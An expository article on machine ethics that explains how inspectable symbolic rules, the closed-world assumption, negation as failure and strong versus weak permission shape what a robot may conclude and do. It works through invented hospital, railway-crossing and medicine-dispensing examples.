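# Closed-world assumptions and inspectable symbolic beliefs as grounds for showing that a machine acts ethically

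## What would count as showing that a robot acts ethically?

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with building machines whose conduct meets ethical standards. The related field of robot ethics concerns the duties of the people who make and use robots. Machine ethics is a small field, and its work is still mostly done in laboratories. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who built one of the earliest such machines, wrote in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025) that no ethical robot was yet in real-world use.

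For decades, robot makers had little need to show that their machines acted ethically. Dennis and Slavkovik point out in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018) that industrial robots could kill but worked in segregated spaces that only trained staff entered, while the robots that shared space with people, such as pool cleaners, were too weak to hurt anyone. Driverless cars and care robots share space with people and are strong enough to hurt them, so their makers will have to show others, including regulators, that the machines behave acceptably.

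One proposal is to write the robot's ethical rules and its information about its surroundings as symbols that a person can read and a program can check. It often relies on a closed-world assumption, under which anything the robot has not recorded as true counts as false.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The usual starting point is a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. It is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses it against the European Union's AI Act. Moor's 2009 restatement, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, begins with *ethical impact agents*, which are machines that do good or harm whether or not anybody intended it. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Moor's examples are the cash machine, which must pay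 out the right amount, and the cockpit alarm that sounds when a plane gets too near the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

A cash machine, which contains nothing about honesty, is an implicit agent. In Moor's terms, it acts according to an ethical principle, whereas an explicit agent acts *from* one. Moor did not tie this distinction to a particular technology and allowed that a machine might acquire its ethics through neural network training. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor also conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

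The two kinds of agent call for different evidence. The makers of an implicit agent have to show that it can't do the forbidden thing. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) uses the example of a robotic floor cleaner that must never push a toddler down the stairs. If its makers can enumerate the environment and check every computation the cleaner could perform in it, and none leads to a push, they can offer a guarantee. Nobody can enumerate an open environment, so the best available evidence there is a theory of how the machine tends to decide, which people refine as they watch it, much as they do with each other.

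Dyrkolbotn and colleagues also disagree with Moor. They argue that a classification based on how a machine reasons internally is no use to a regulator, because the internals are too complex and opaque to examine. They would call an agent explicit only where nobody can guarantee its compliance. This produces some odd labels, such as "implicit" for the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin designed to veto unlawful uses of lethal force by a weapon system. Dennis and Slavkovik's survey of the same year lists the governor among explicitly ethical systems, and Slavkovik co-wrote both papers. Moor's sense of "explicit" suits the present question better, because readable symbols are meant to let people examine the internals.

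Dennis and Slavkovik think implicit agents are clearly preferable where they are adequate, because engineers can assess their moral choices while building them. Explicit agents are for settings too complex or unpredictable for that. The ambitious hope behind readable symbols is therefore to give explicit agents something like the assurance that engineers can already give for a cash machine.

### Symbols, rules and beliefs

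A symbol, in this setting, is a string of characters that stands for something, and a sentence of symbols stands for a claim that can be true or false. A *knowledge base* is a collection of such sentences. Here is an invented one for a robot on a hospital ward:

```
human(ann).
near(ann, stairwell).
hazard(stairwell).
danger(X) if human(X) and near(X, Y) and hazard(Y).
warn(X) if danger(X).
```

The first three lines are facts and the other two are rules, in which the capital letters stand for any individual. If X is `ann` and Y is `stairwell`, all the conditions of the danger rule are among the facts, so the program may add `danger(ann)`. That satisfies the condition of the last rule, so the program adds `warn(ann)`. Producing new sentences from old ones by a stated rule is called *inference*. Without the line `near(ann, stairwell)`, the program can derive neither conclusion.

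In *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023) stress that symbol names have meaning only for the people who chose them, not for the computer. If `danger` were replaced with `q7` throughout, every step of the derivation would still follow. In their system, the answer "no" means only that a claim does not follow from the knowledge base, so the claim may still be true.

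The separate lines let an observer say why a program issued a warning, which the right warning alone would not show. Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004) illustrates this with two short programs that print the colours of things. Both print that snow is white, grass is green and, wrongly, the sky is yellow, so testing their output on those questions would not tell them apart. One program consists of bare instructions about what to print for each word. The other contains the sentence `color(snow,white)` and works out the colour of grass from two further sentences, that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green. Removing either of those two stops the program from answering "green", which entitles an observer to say that it printed "green" *because* of them. Repairs are also easier, since correcting the one false sentence about the sky fixes every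 routine that uses it.

Robots need to act as well as answer questions, and many researchers use *BDI agents* for this purpose. BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions, and the scheme goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human planning. Beliefs are the sentences the agent currently treats as true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it has adopted for active pursuit. Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* that intentions have to be consistent with one another, though desires need not be. The terms come from folk psychology, but in the program they refer only to data structures.

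In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) built an agent of this type into a robot's *ethical layer*, a separate component that compares the tasks open to the robot and passes on the most ethical one. On each cycle the agent updates its beliefs from incoming data, removes any goals it has achieved, then selects a rule and executes it. Each rule has a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a body, which is what the agent does when the guard holds. If several guards hold at once, the agent takes the first matching rule on the list. On the hospital ward, `danger(X)` could be the guard and the spoken warning the body.

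A *subsymbolic* system has no such lines. Agiollo and Omicini use the word for models that work purely by numerical processing, especially neural networks, whose contents are numbers called weights. A network trained on enough pictures of people near stairs might warn Ann as reliably as the five-line program, or much more so. But its information about stairwells would be spread across many weights, and an inspector would find nothing corresponding to `hazard(stairwell)` to read or delete. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues made the strong judgement that it was "virtually impossible" to extract the explanations they wanted from such networks.

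Agents that run on large language models blur the contrast a little. Agiollo and Omicini complain that the builders of these agents increasingly treat explicit beliefs and goals as unnecessary, but they also point out that many of the agents keep a description of the world in ordinary text. Anyone can read that text, but it has no defined meaning because no stated rule determines what follows from it.

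### Trials, records and proofs

People want evidence that a robot acts ethically for different purposes. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) lists developers looking for remaining faults, owners who want the machine to respect their own norms, and regulators and insurers who have to assign responsibility. There are broadly three kinds of evidence.

Trials are the obvious way to show that a robot acts ethically. Winfield describes an arena in which one robot played a human walking towards a hole. The ethical robot carried a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which it could use about every half second to run through some 30 possible next actions, score the predicted outcomes for danger and pick the least bad. It headed off the "human" in every run. Winfield's team then added a second "human", also heading for danger, and on many runs the robot dithered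 because it could change its decision every half second. In one run both "humans" ended up in the hole, although the robot could easily have reached one of them. The earlier runs had given no hint of this problem. Trials have the great merit of using real wheels and sensors, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought to stage.

A record of a robot's past decisions can help explain why it acted as it did, which trials leave open. Bremner and colleagues gave their robot an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder, which logs the workings of the ethical layer. They argue that logging sensor data and control signals is not enough, because an investigator also has to see how the robot reached its conclusions from the data. This is fairly easy with a BDI agent, because its log can hold its past beliefs and goals alongside its actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and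 Robots* (2020) describes how a program can pick out from such a log the beliefs and goals that explain a given action.

Moor would probably have approved of inspecting a robot's reasoning. Because people disagree about ethics, he expected a robot's justifications to be more credible evidence of its competence than a comparison of its decisions with human ones. But a persuasive justification may have nothing to do with what produced the action. A log of the robot's inference avoids this problem, provided the program acted on what was logged.

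A proof can cover behaviour that nobody has staged or observed. Engineers state a property in formal logic, describe the system mathematically, and show that the property holds in every case the description allows. In model checking, a common method, a program searches those cases automatically. Charisi and colleagues call testing less exhaustive than proof but expect it to remain crucial wherever a machine interacts with the real world. A study that modelled a robot like Winfield's on a five-by-five grid illustrates why. The robot's computed chances of rescuing a person differed greatly from the experimental results. Dennis and Slavkovik report that this was largely because the modelled environment differed so much from the one in the experiments.

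Bremner and colleagues think a proof can show that an agent acts for the right reasons, meaning that it chooses as its code requires, given the information it has. They acknowledge that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

### Following a code and having the right one

All of this evidence concerns whether a machine follows its rules, but the rules may be bad. Dennis and Slavkovik treat deciding what ethical conduct to ask of a machine as a separate challenge from building the machine so that a regulator can determine whether it behaves that way.

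The robot that Bremner and colleagues verified illustrates the gap between obeying a code and acting ethically. Its code was adapted from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics: a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. The team chose the laws because they are familiar and simple, and claimed no other merit for them. Moor observes that the clause about inaction might require a robot to roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. If it does, proving that a robot obeys the laws would also prove that it behaves in these ways.

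The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), raised a similar but friendly objection to his earlier robot. She agreed that it takes account of one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. That it chooses the right action all things considered would be a much stronger claim. Readable symbols could therefore support only the narrower claim that a machine follows the code somebody chose for it.

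### The argument for inspectable symbols

The case for that narrower claim has four steps:

1. The robot's beliefs and rules have a defined meaning.
2. The recorded facts are complete on the matters that count.
3. The robot's actions follow from those facts by the rules.
4. An inspector can therefore derive the robot's conduct in advance, or reconstruct it afterwards.

An inspector can do this on paper with the hospital knowledge base. The five lines yield `warn(ann)`, so the robot will warn Ann if it works as designed. If it has already warned her, the inspector can see in the log which lines led to the warning.

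Suppose Ann is standing at the top of the stairs, but a camera fault has kept `near(ann, stairwell)` out of the knowledge base, so the robot stays silent. The inspector can still reconstruct exactly why. No recorded fact put Ann near a hazard, so no rule called for a warning. Explaining past conduct therefore does not require complete facts. Completeness matters when the inspector wants to predict what the robot will do from the state of the ward, which may include things the robot has missed. It also matters for getting from "the robot followed its rules, given its beliefs" to the claim a regulator cares about, that "the robot did what its code requires of someone standing next to Ann".

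Completeness is also the premise researchers are least likely to state. Dennis and Slavkovik observe that researchers throughout machine ethics assume the ethical reasoner will have complex and sometimes highly nuanced information, but seldom acknowledge the assumption. They note that Arkin did acknowledge it. Charisi and colleagues consider symbolic methods best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the context of each decision. These are roughly the domains where completeness could hold.

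*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) gives the standard definition of a BDI agent, whose beliefs are "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" information about itself and its environment. A robot that has to act on such beliefs needs a policy for the facts it does not have. The simplest is the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from the robot's beliefs as false.

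## What does the closed-world assumption let a robot conclude?

A knowledge base can imply a fact that it doesn't state, so "missing" needs an exact definition. For example, the hospital knowledge base doesn't contain `danger(ann)`, but its lines imply it. The standard definition comes from *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter presented at a workshop in Toulouse and published as a book chapter in 1978.

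The definition concerns *ground atoms*, which are simple claims with no variables and no "and", "or" or "not" in them, such as `near(ann, stairwell)`. A knowledge base *entails* an atom if the atom has to be true whenever everything in the knowledge base is true. To close a knowledge base (KB), one keeps all of it and adds the negation of every ground atom that it does not entail:

```
closed(KB) = KB ∪ { ¬A : A is a ground atom and KB does not entail A }
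```

The robot may then conclude whatever follows from the enlarged set. Under the opposite policy, the *open-world assumption*, it may conclude only what follows from the original knowledge base, so many atoms remain undecided.

### Why databases and planners rely on it

Reiter's example is a school database with four teachers, three students and a table of four facts about who teaches whom. The table lists teachers a and b as teaching student B. Ordinary logic doesn't let us conclude that c and d do not teach B, as most people would, because nothing in the table rules it out. For that conclusion to follow, someone would have to add the negative facts, and there are eight of them, twice as many as the positive ones. The imbalance gets much worse as databases grow. A ward with 30 patients and 500 medicines has 15,000 possible patient-medicine pairs, and perhaps a few dozen of those are allergies.

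Under the closed-world assumption, nobody has to write down the negative facts or compute them. Reiter proved that a program can find who doesn't teach B by looking up who does and removing those names from the list of teachers.

Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions, have a similar need because many actions have negative conditions. For example, a robot can drive through a doorway only if nothing blocks it, and listing every object that is not in the doorway would be impractical. Designers therefore usually list only what is true in a situation and let the planner treat everything else as false. In PLANNER, an early language for writing theorem-proving programs for robots, and in the logic programming language Prolog, "not" means "not provable". Reiter pointed out that his definition was closely related to this kind of negation.

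This convenience depends on a strong premise, which Reiter put as "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the school did not know whether teacher a taught student C, leaving that pair out of the table would amount to denying it. Reiter thought that most applications met this condition, which was reasonable for the databases he had in mind. His other example is an airline database. A clerk who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse can safely conclude that it doesn't fly there, because the airline decides which flights exist and writes the list itself. But a robot's beliefs about a hospital ward come from cameras and other people's notes, so the lack of a recorded allergy doesn't show that Ben has none.

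### Who is on the list

Subtracting names from a list works only if the list is complete and each person appears on it once. Reiter stated these conditions as separate assumptions in the abstract of a talk, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981). *Domain closure* is the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. *Unique names* is the assumption that different names stand for different individuals.

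Suppose a robot may shut a heavy fire door only if the corridor is empty, and its knowledge base mentions two people, Ann and Ben, but places neither in the corridor. Closing the knowledge base lets the robot conclude that Ann is not in the corridor and that Ben is not there either. "The corridor is empty" follows only if Ann and Ben are the only people who could be there. A visitor who never signed in has no name in the knowledge base, so neither conclusion is about her, and domain closure amounts to assuming that she does not exist. Poole and Mackworth make the logical point with university courses in *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, another section of their textbook. By ordinary logic, a list of enrolments can never establish that a course is empty, because there could always be a student whom nobody listed.

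Their example for unique names is a list of three students, Huan, Manpreet and Karan. To conclude that Kim is not a student, a program has to establish that Kim is a different person from all three, since "Kim" might be Karan's nickname. On a hospital ward, the same assumption could harm a patient. If the admissions desk has entered Ann twice, as `ann` and as `patient17`, and only the first entry lists her allergy, a program that assumes unique names will conclude that `patient17` is someone else, who has no allergy.

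This scheme does not handle people who are present but unidentified well. A figure on a camera might be Ann or a stranger. Databases mark such cases with a *null value*, a placeholder for an individual whose identity is unknown but about whom something else is known. Reiter (1983) reported that researchers did not generally agree on what a null value means.

### When closing a knowledge base produces a contradiction

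A knowledge base that contains only "p or q" does not entail p, because p could be false and q true. For the same reason, it does not entail q. The closed-world assumption therefore adds both "not p" and "not q", which together contradict "p or q".

Ordinary information often has this form. In another of Reiter's examples, every person is in one of two cities, but the database does not record which city some of them are in. A hospital's tracking system might report that Ben is on ward 1 or ward 2. A robot that applies the closed-world assumption to this report will conclude that he is on neither ward, which contradicts the report. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot using that logic could then derive an instruction to give any medicine to anyone.

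Reiter proved that this cannot happen with a consistent set of *Horn* clauses. These include plain facts, rules with a single conclusion, such as "C if A and B", and prohibitions of the form "not both A and B". All five lines of the hospital knowledge base are Horn clauses. With only facts and rules, a program can apply the rules to the facts until it derives nothing new, then safely declare every remaining atom false. This would break the rule "C if A and B" only if C were declared false while A and B were true. That cannot happen, because a program that had derived A and B would also have derived C. The same method does not work for "p or q", because that statement does not determine which of the two to derive.

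A consistent Horn database always stays consistent under the closed-world assumption. Some non-Horn databases do too, but Reiter knew of no exact test for identifying them. Other logicians redefined the assumption. *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange* (2011) lists several variants, including Jack Minker's generalised closed-world assumption. When a database contains only "p or q", Minker's version avoids the contradiction by leaving both p and q undecided.

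A consistent knowledge base may still contain false statements. If Ben is allergic to penicillin but nobody has recorded it, the closed knowledge base includes the statement that he is not allergic, and this error produces no contradiction.

### Negation as failure

Reiter's definition specifies which atoms count as false, but a program also needs a way to find them. Apt's survey of logic programming rejects the closed-world rule as ineffective, meaning that for logic programs in general, no procedure can determine in every case that a claim has no proof. (Reiter's databases avoid this problem because they have only finitely many ground atoms.) In practice, programs use a more limited test called *negation as failure*. To establish `not p`, the program tries to prove `p`, and `not p` succeeds if every attempt ends without a proof.

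Suppose the ward robot may leave a person alone if that person is not in danger:

```
leave(X) if human(X) and not danger(X).
```

To check whether the robot may leave Ann, the program starts a separate proof of `danger(ann)`. If the camera fault has kept `near(ann, stairwell)` out of the knowledge base, that proof fails, `not danger(ann)` succeeds, and the robot leaves Ann at the top of the stairs. The robot has now derived permission to leave her, whereas with only the five original lines it just failed to derive a warning.

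Why should a failed proof count as evidence that a claim is false? Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, answered that a logic program should be read as a set of definitions, even though its author wrote only "if". In what is now called *Clark's completion*, one gathers all the rules that have a given conclusion and replaces "if" with "if and only if". The completed rule for danger is:

```
danger(X) if and only if
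    human(X) and, for some Y, near(X, Y) and hazard(Y).
```

Under the closed-world assumption, a robot can conclude that an atom is false if no fact or rule supports it. In *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)*, Reiter (1982) described this step as assuming that the stated sufficient conditions are also necessary.

The original safety rule gives one way for a person to be in danger, and the completed rule makes it the only way. The robot would therefore conclude that a patient choking in bed, far from any listed hazard, is not in danger. The closed-world assumption covers missing rules as well as missing facts, although it is usually introduced as a policy about facts. A better sensor would not supply a rule that the designer forgot.

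Clark showed that negation as failure yields only negative facts that follow from the program's completion. Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for programs made of Horn rules, so for these programs negation as failure and the completion agree on which ground atoms are false.

The completion and negation as failure do not always agree with Reiter's definition. Suppose a patient counts as contagious if they share a room with someone contagious, Ann and Ben share a room, and the knowledge base lists nobody as contagious. Neither "Ann is contagious" nor "Ben is contagious" follows, so Reiter's closure makes both false. The completion implies only that Ann is contagious if and only if Ben is, so both could be contagious. A simple negation-as-failure program never answers, because checking Ann requires checking Ben, which requires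 checking Ann again.

Circular rules that contain "not" cause worse problems. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a rule that says `a` holds if `a` does not hold. The completion of this rule is a contradiction. If a designer writes "give the medicine unless you should withhold it" and "withhold it unless you should give it", the completion requires the robot to do exactly one of the two but does not determine which. If no atom depends on itself, directly or indirectly, the completion is always consistent and gives every atom one truth value.

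### The railway crossing

Negation as failure gives the same result whether somebody has found a statement to be false or nobody has checked it. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, saw this as an important limitation of logic programming, which gave programmers no direct way to handle incomplete information. They added a second negation, written here with a minus sign, which they called classical and others call strong or *explicit negation*. The statement `-p` holds only if the knowledge base contains it or a rule derives it.

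The usual illustration comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. A school bus may cross a railway line if no train is approaching. A programmer could write that condition in two ways:

```
cross if not train.
cross if -train.
```

With `not train`, the bus may cross if it has no information about a train, whereas with `-train` it needs evidence that no train is coming. Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming*, call the version with `-train` safer. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) explains why: if no signal arrives, there may be no train or the sensors may be faulty, and `not train` holds in both cases.

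Having two negations also lets a program detect when it has no information either way, because it can test whether both `train` and `-train` are absent from the record. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses a version of the crossing example with three rules. The vehicle waits if there is evidence of a train, crosses if there is evidence of no train, and listens if there is no evidence either way.

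After the train in the example has gone by, the program should remove `train` and put nothing in its place, so that the vehicle goes back to listening. A programmer who has two negations available could still make the mistake of replacing `train` with `-train`, since the train has visibly left. The vehicle would then cross at once, perhaps into the path of a second train.

The evidence for `-train` has to come from somewhere, and it may itself rest on a failure to find something. In *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, the bus derives "no train is approaching" from two conditions: there is no evidence of a train, and the driver is wearing glasses. This is a closed-world assumption about trains, restricted to drivers who would have seen one. Explicit negation has not removed the assumption, but it has confined it to one rule with a stated condition.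 (Closing some predicates while leaving others open is one of the main remedies for incomplete knowledge.)

### A robot that gives medicine

The same choice arises for an invented robot that hands out medicine to two patients. A doctor has prescribed penicillin for both, and the knowledge base records one allergy:

```
prescribed(ann, penicillin).
prescribed(ben, penicillin).
allergic(ann, penicillin).
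```

Its designer can choose between a lenient rule and a strict one:

```
lenient:  give(X, M) if prescribed(X, M) and not allergic(X, M).
strict:   give(X, M) if prescribed(X, M) and -allergic(X, M).
```

Under the lenient rule, the program first tries to prove `allergic(ann, penicillin)`. It finds this on record, so `not allergic(ann, penicillin)` fails, and nothing else could justify a dose for Ann. For Ben, the program fails to prove an allergy. His prescription is on record, so the program derives `give(ben, penicillin)` and he gets the medicine.

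Under the strict rule, Ann still gets no penicillin, and neither does Ben, because the knowledge base contains neither `-allergic(ann, penicillin)` nor `-allergic(ben, penicillin)`. If a nurse takes Ben's history, finds no allergy and enters that result, the strict rule yields `give(ben, penicillin)` too.

| What the knowledge base holds about Ben and penicillin | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
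| `allergic(ben, penicillin)` | no dose | no dose |
| nothing | dose | no dose |
| `-allergic(ben, penicillin)` | dose | dose |

The rules differ only when the knowledge base contains nothing about Ben's allergies. A nurse may have asked him and, as is usual with a closed database, not recorded his negative answer. Or he may have arrived unconscious and nobody has asked. The three recorded facts are the same in both cases, so the lenient rule produces the same dose.

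Under the strict rule, Ben goes without penicillin that he may need, and someone has to record a result for every relevant pair of patient and medicine. A designer could reduce the harm by adding a rule like the one for listening at the crossing: the robot asks a nurse whenever a patient has a prescription and the knowledge base contains neither `allergic` nor `-allergic` for that patient and medicine. The strict rule also doesn't protect against false entries. If the nurse wrote `-allergic(ben, penicillin)` on the wrong chart, the robot would give him the dose under both rules.

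### Closing danger and closing safety

It might seem from this that the closed-world assumption is the reckless policy and that the strict rule works by giving it up. This isn't quite right. Aguado and colleagues note that answer set programming, the branch of logic programming that uses both negations most, normally treats `-train` as just another atom, with a ban on its being true together with `train`. In the same way, one could rename `-allergic(X, M)` as `cleared(X, M)` and write the strict rule without any negation at all:

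```
give(X, M) if prescribed(X, M) and cleared(X, M).
```

Under the closed-world assumption, the robot treats any fact that its knowledge base does not entail as false. The knowledge base does not entail `cleared(ben, penicillin)`, so the robot concludes that Ben is not cleared and does not give him a dose.

What a robot concludes from missing information depends on which predicate the designer closes. If the knowledge base lists dangers, the robot assumes that anything unlisted is not dangerous, and goes ahead unless somebody has warned it. It holds back if the knowledge base instead lists what people have checked and found safe, because it then treats anything unlisted as not cleared. In the bus example with the driver's glasses, the program closes safety, so unless it can establish that no train is approaching, it derives that the bus must not cross.

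Many systems assume that a danger is absent unless it has been reported, often for good reasons. Poole and Mackworth describe a model of a house's wiring in which a circuit breaker counts as working unless the user has reported it broken. Since most breakers work, listing only the faults saves the user time. This default is sensible for diagnosing why a light is off, but an electrician's robot that relied on it before touching a wire would treat a breaker that nobody had inspected as working.

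"Acts unless warned" describes closing danger only where danger is a reason to refrain. For the ward robot in the five-line example, danger is the reason to *act*, so a missing fact keeps it silent. What the two robots have in common is that each behaves as it would if all were well. To close safety on the ward robot, a designer would have it warn everyone whom it could not establish to be clear of hazards:

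```
warn(X) if human(X) and not clear(X).
```

That robot would warn Ann despite the camera fault. It would also warn many people who are just sitting quietly in chairs, and they might soon start to ignore its warnings.

Withholding a medicine can also cause harm. If the medicine is adrenaline and Ben is in anaphylactic shock, a robot that waits for clearance may let him die. The asymmetry lets a designer choose which way the robot errs when information is missing, but the designer has to judge which error is worse, and the answer can differ from one medicine to the next.

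### Conclusions that one new fact withdraws

Ordinary logic and plain Horn rules are *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. With negation as failure, a new premise can remove one. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a program that helps people choose a holiday resort. Given only its general rules, the program concludes that a resort is away from the beach. When the user adds that the resort is on the beach, the program withdraws that conclusion and infers that guests can swim there. When the user adds that the beach is on an enclosed bay near a big city, the program withdraws the conclusion that guests can swim. It restores that conclusion when the user adds that the city is in British Columbia.

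For the medicine robot, suppose a safety officer checks the knowledge base on Monday, confirms that the lenient rule yields `give(ben, penicillin)`, sees nothing that forbids the dose, and signs off the robot's plan. On Tuesday Ben's sister telephones, and a nurse adds one line:

```
allergic(ben, penicillin).
```

The conclusion `give(ben, penicillin)` no longer follows, although nobody has deleted or corrected anything. This is what everyone would want, but it means the officer's assurance from Monday no longer holds, even though the reasoning behind it contained no mistake. The assurance applied to one particular knowledge base, and any new fact might invalidate it. A more general assurance would survive whatever else anybody adds, provided the lenient rule remains the only rule for giving medicine: the robot will never derive a dose of a medicine for a patient with a recorded allergy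 to it. But this assurance covers only recorded allergies, and it would have been just as true on Monday, when Ben was about to get the penicillin.

Under the lenient rule, losing a fact can be more dangerous than gaining one, because missing data can give the robot a new permission. If a software update deletes `allergic(ann, penicillin)`, the rule immediately yields `give(ann, penicillin)`. The strict rule contains no negation as failure, so it is monotonic, which means that deleting facts can remove permitted doses but never add one.

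Under the strict rule, a new fact can also contradict one already recorded. Suppose a nurse had cleared Ben by entering `-allergic(ben, penicillin)` before his sister called. If someone then adds `allergic(ben, penicillin)`, the program has no acceptable solution until somebody finds out which line is wrong, because the rules forbid both from being true. The lenient robot's knowledge base would show no conflict, because the robot had assumed that Ben wasn't allergic without recording it.

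## If the ethical rules are silent, may the robot act?

The medicine robot's lenient and strict rules differ on what to do when the robot doesn't know whether Ben is allergic to penicillin. A robot can also have all the facts but lack a rule. Suppose Ben's brother asks the ward robot for the results of Ben's blood test. The robot has correctly recorded who is asking, what the results are, and that Ben has expressed no wishes about them. But its ethical code covers medicines, restraint and life support, and its writers never considered who may hear test results. Better sensors wouldn't help, because the robot isn't missing any facts.

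A designer therefore needs one default for gaps in the ethical code and another for gaps in the facts, and can choose them separately. For example, a robot could treat unrecorded allergies as nonexistent and still refuse any action its ethical code does not expressly allow.

### Two kinds of permission

*Deontic logic* is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. It puts an operator in front of the description of an act: O(a) for "a is obligatory", P(a) for "a is permitted" and F(a) for "a is forbidden". In the standard version, O is enough to define the other two:

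```
F(a)  =  O(not a)
P(a)  =  not O(not a)
```

An act is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, and permitted otherwise. A standard axiom rules out conflicting obligations, so O(a) and O(not a) can't both hold. Anything obligatory is therefore also permitted.

On this definition, permission is just the absence of a prohibition. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright once accepted this view but rejected it in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). He argued that nobody can list every kind of act, because new kinds keep appearing. Nobody could get drunk, for instance, before people discovered alcohol. There will always be many acts that a lawgiver has never thought about, and these differ from acts the lawgiver has considered and decided to allow.

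Von Wright called an act *weakly* permitted if it is not forbidden, and *strongly* permitted if the lawgiver's norms also cover it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with a set of rules about pets. Having a cat is strongly permitted because one rule expressly allows both having a cat and not having one, while having a bobcat is only weakly permitted because no rule mentions bobcats.

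The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin turned this into a distinction about what follows from a code. They began from an ambiguity in sentences such as "you may park here", which can either give a permission or report that somebody has given one. According to Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, they used separate operators for the reports. An authority strongly permits an act if "this act is permitted" follows from what the authority has laid down. It weakly permits the act if "this act is permitted" is merely compatible with what it has laid down. In terms of a robot's code:

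```
strongly permitted:  the code entails P(a)
weakly permitted:    the code does not entail F(a)
```

Telling Ben's brother the results is weakly but not strongly permitted. Treating weak permission as enough means making a closed-world assumption about prohibitions, namely that if the robot can't derive a ban, there isn't one.

A robot may also fail to derive a ban because its rules conflict. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a park with two rules: vehicles must not enter, and in an emergency they must enter. If nobody has specified which rule is stronger, the paper's logic derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation. An ambulance at the gate is then weakly permitted to go in and also to stay out, although the people who wrote the rules clearly had views about both.

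### Proof of permission or absence of a ban

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions that "can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic." People choose an ethical code and translate it into the logic, then add general truths and facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. Every meaningful action must be proved at least permissible, and the robot must also carry out its obligations as far as they do not conflict. If automated reasoning is inconclusive, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults its human overseers.

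Bringsjord and colleagues give an example with two robots in an intensive care unit. One patient is on life support, and another needs an expensive painkiller. The robots could switch off the life support to obtain organs for five other people, or delay the painkiller to save money. The researchers wrote four candidate ethical codes, some of which required one or both of these actions, and checked whether each code guaranteed the best outcome, in which the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the painkiller. Only the code that forbade both actions did. Overseers could therefore compare codes before deploying the robots.

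The chosen code has no gaps in this example, because there are only two actions and it covers both. The paper assumes that in a real hospital the code would also be complete, classifying every "primitive action" open to the robots as permissible, obligatory or forbidden. Von Wright's argument counts against this assumption. A robot may well have a finite list of basic actions, such as gripping, lifting and speaking, but permission to speak does not settle whether it may read out Ben's results. If the list also has to distinguish between the different things a robot could say, it has no obvious end.

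*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for weapons as a separate module that intercepts commands from the rest of the system. If a command involves lethal force, the governor gathers evidence in logical form, assuming that the system has identified the target correctly. It then vetoes any action that would break a listed prohibition or leave an obligation unmet. If the action passes, the governor looks for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage.

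The obligation test makes the governor stricter than "anything not forbidden is allowed". In Arkin's prototype, the governor blocks a lethal attack unless at least one active rule requires it, such as a rule that enemy convoys must be engaged. The governor is permissive in other ways, since it treats the list of prohibitions as complete and lets non-lethal actions through unexamined.

For a ward robot, the two approaches come down to these rules, where `not` is negation as failure:

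```
proof:  do(A) if permitted(A).
veto:   do(A) if not forbidden(A).
```

When Ben's brother asks for the test results, the robot can derive neither `permitted` nor `forbidden`. Given the same facts and code, a robot following the proof rule says nothing and calls a nurse, while one following the veto rule reads him the results.

The proof robot's makers could also use its records to claim that the ethical code allowed everything it did, and could produce the derivation for each action. The veto robot's records would support only the claim that it did nothing it had found to be forbidden.

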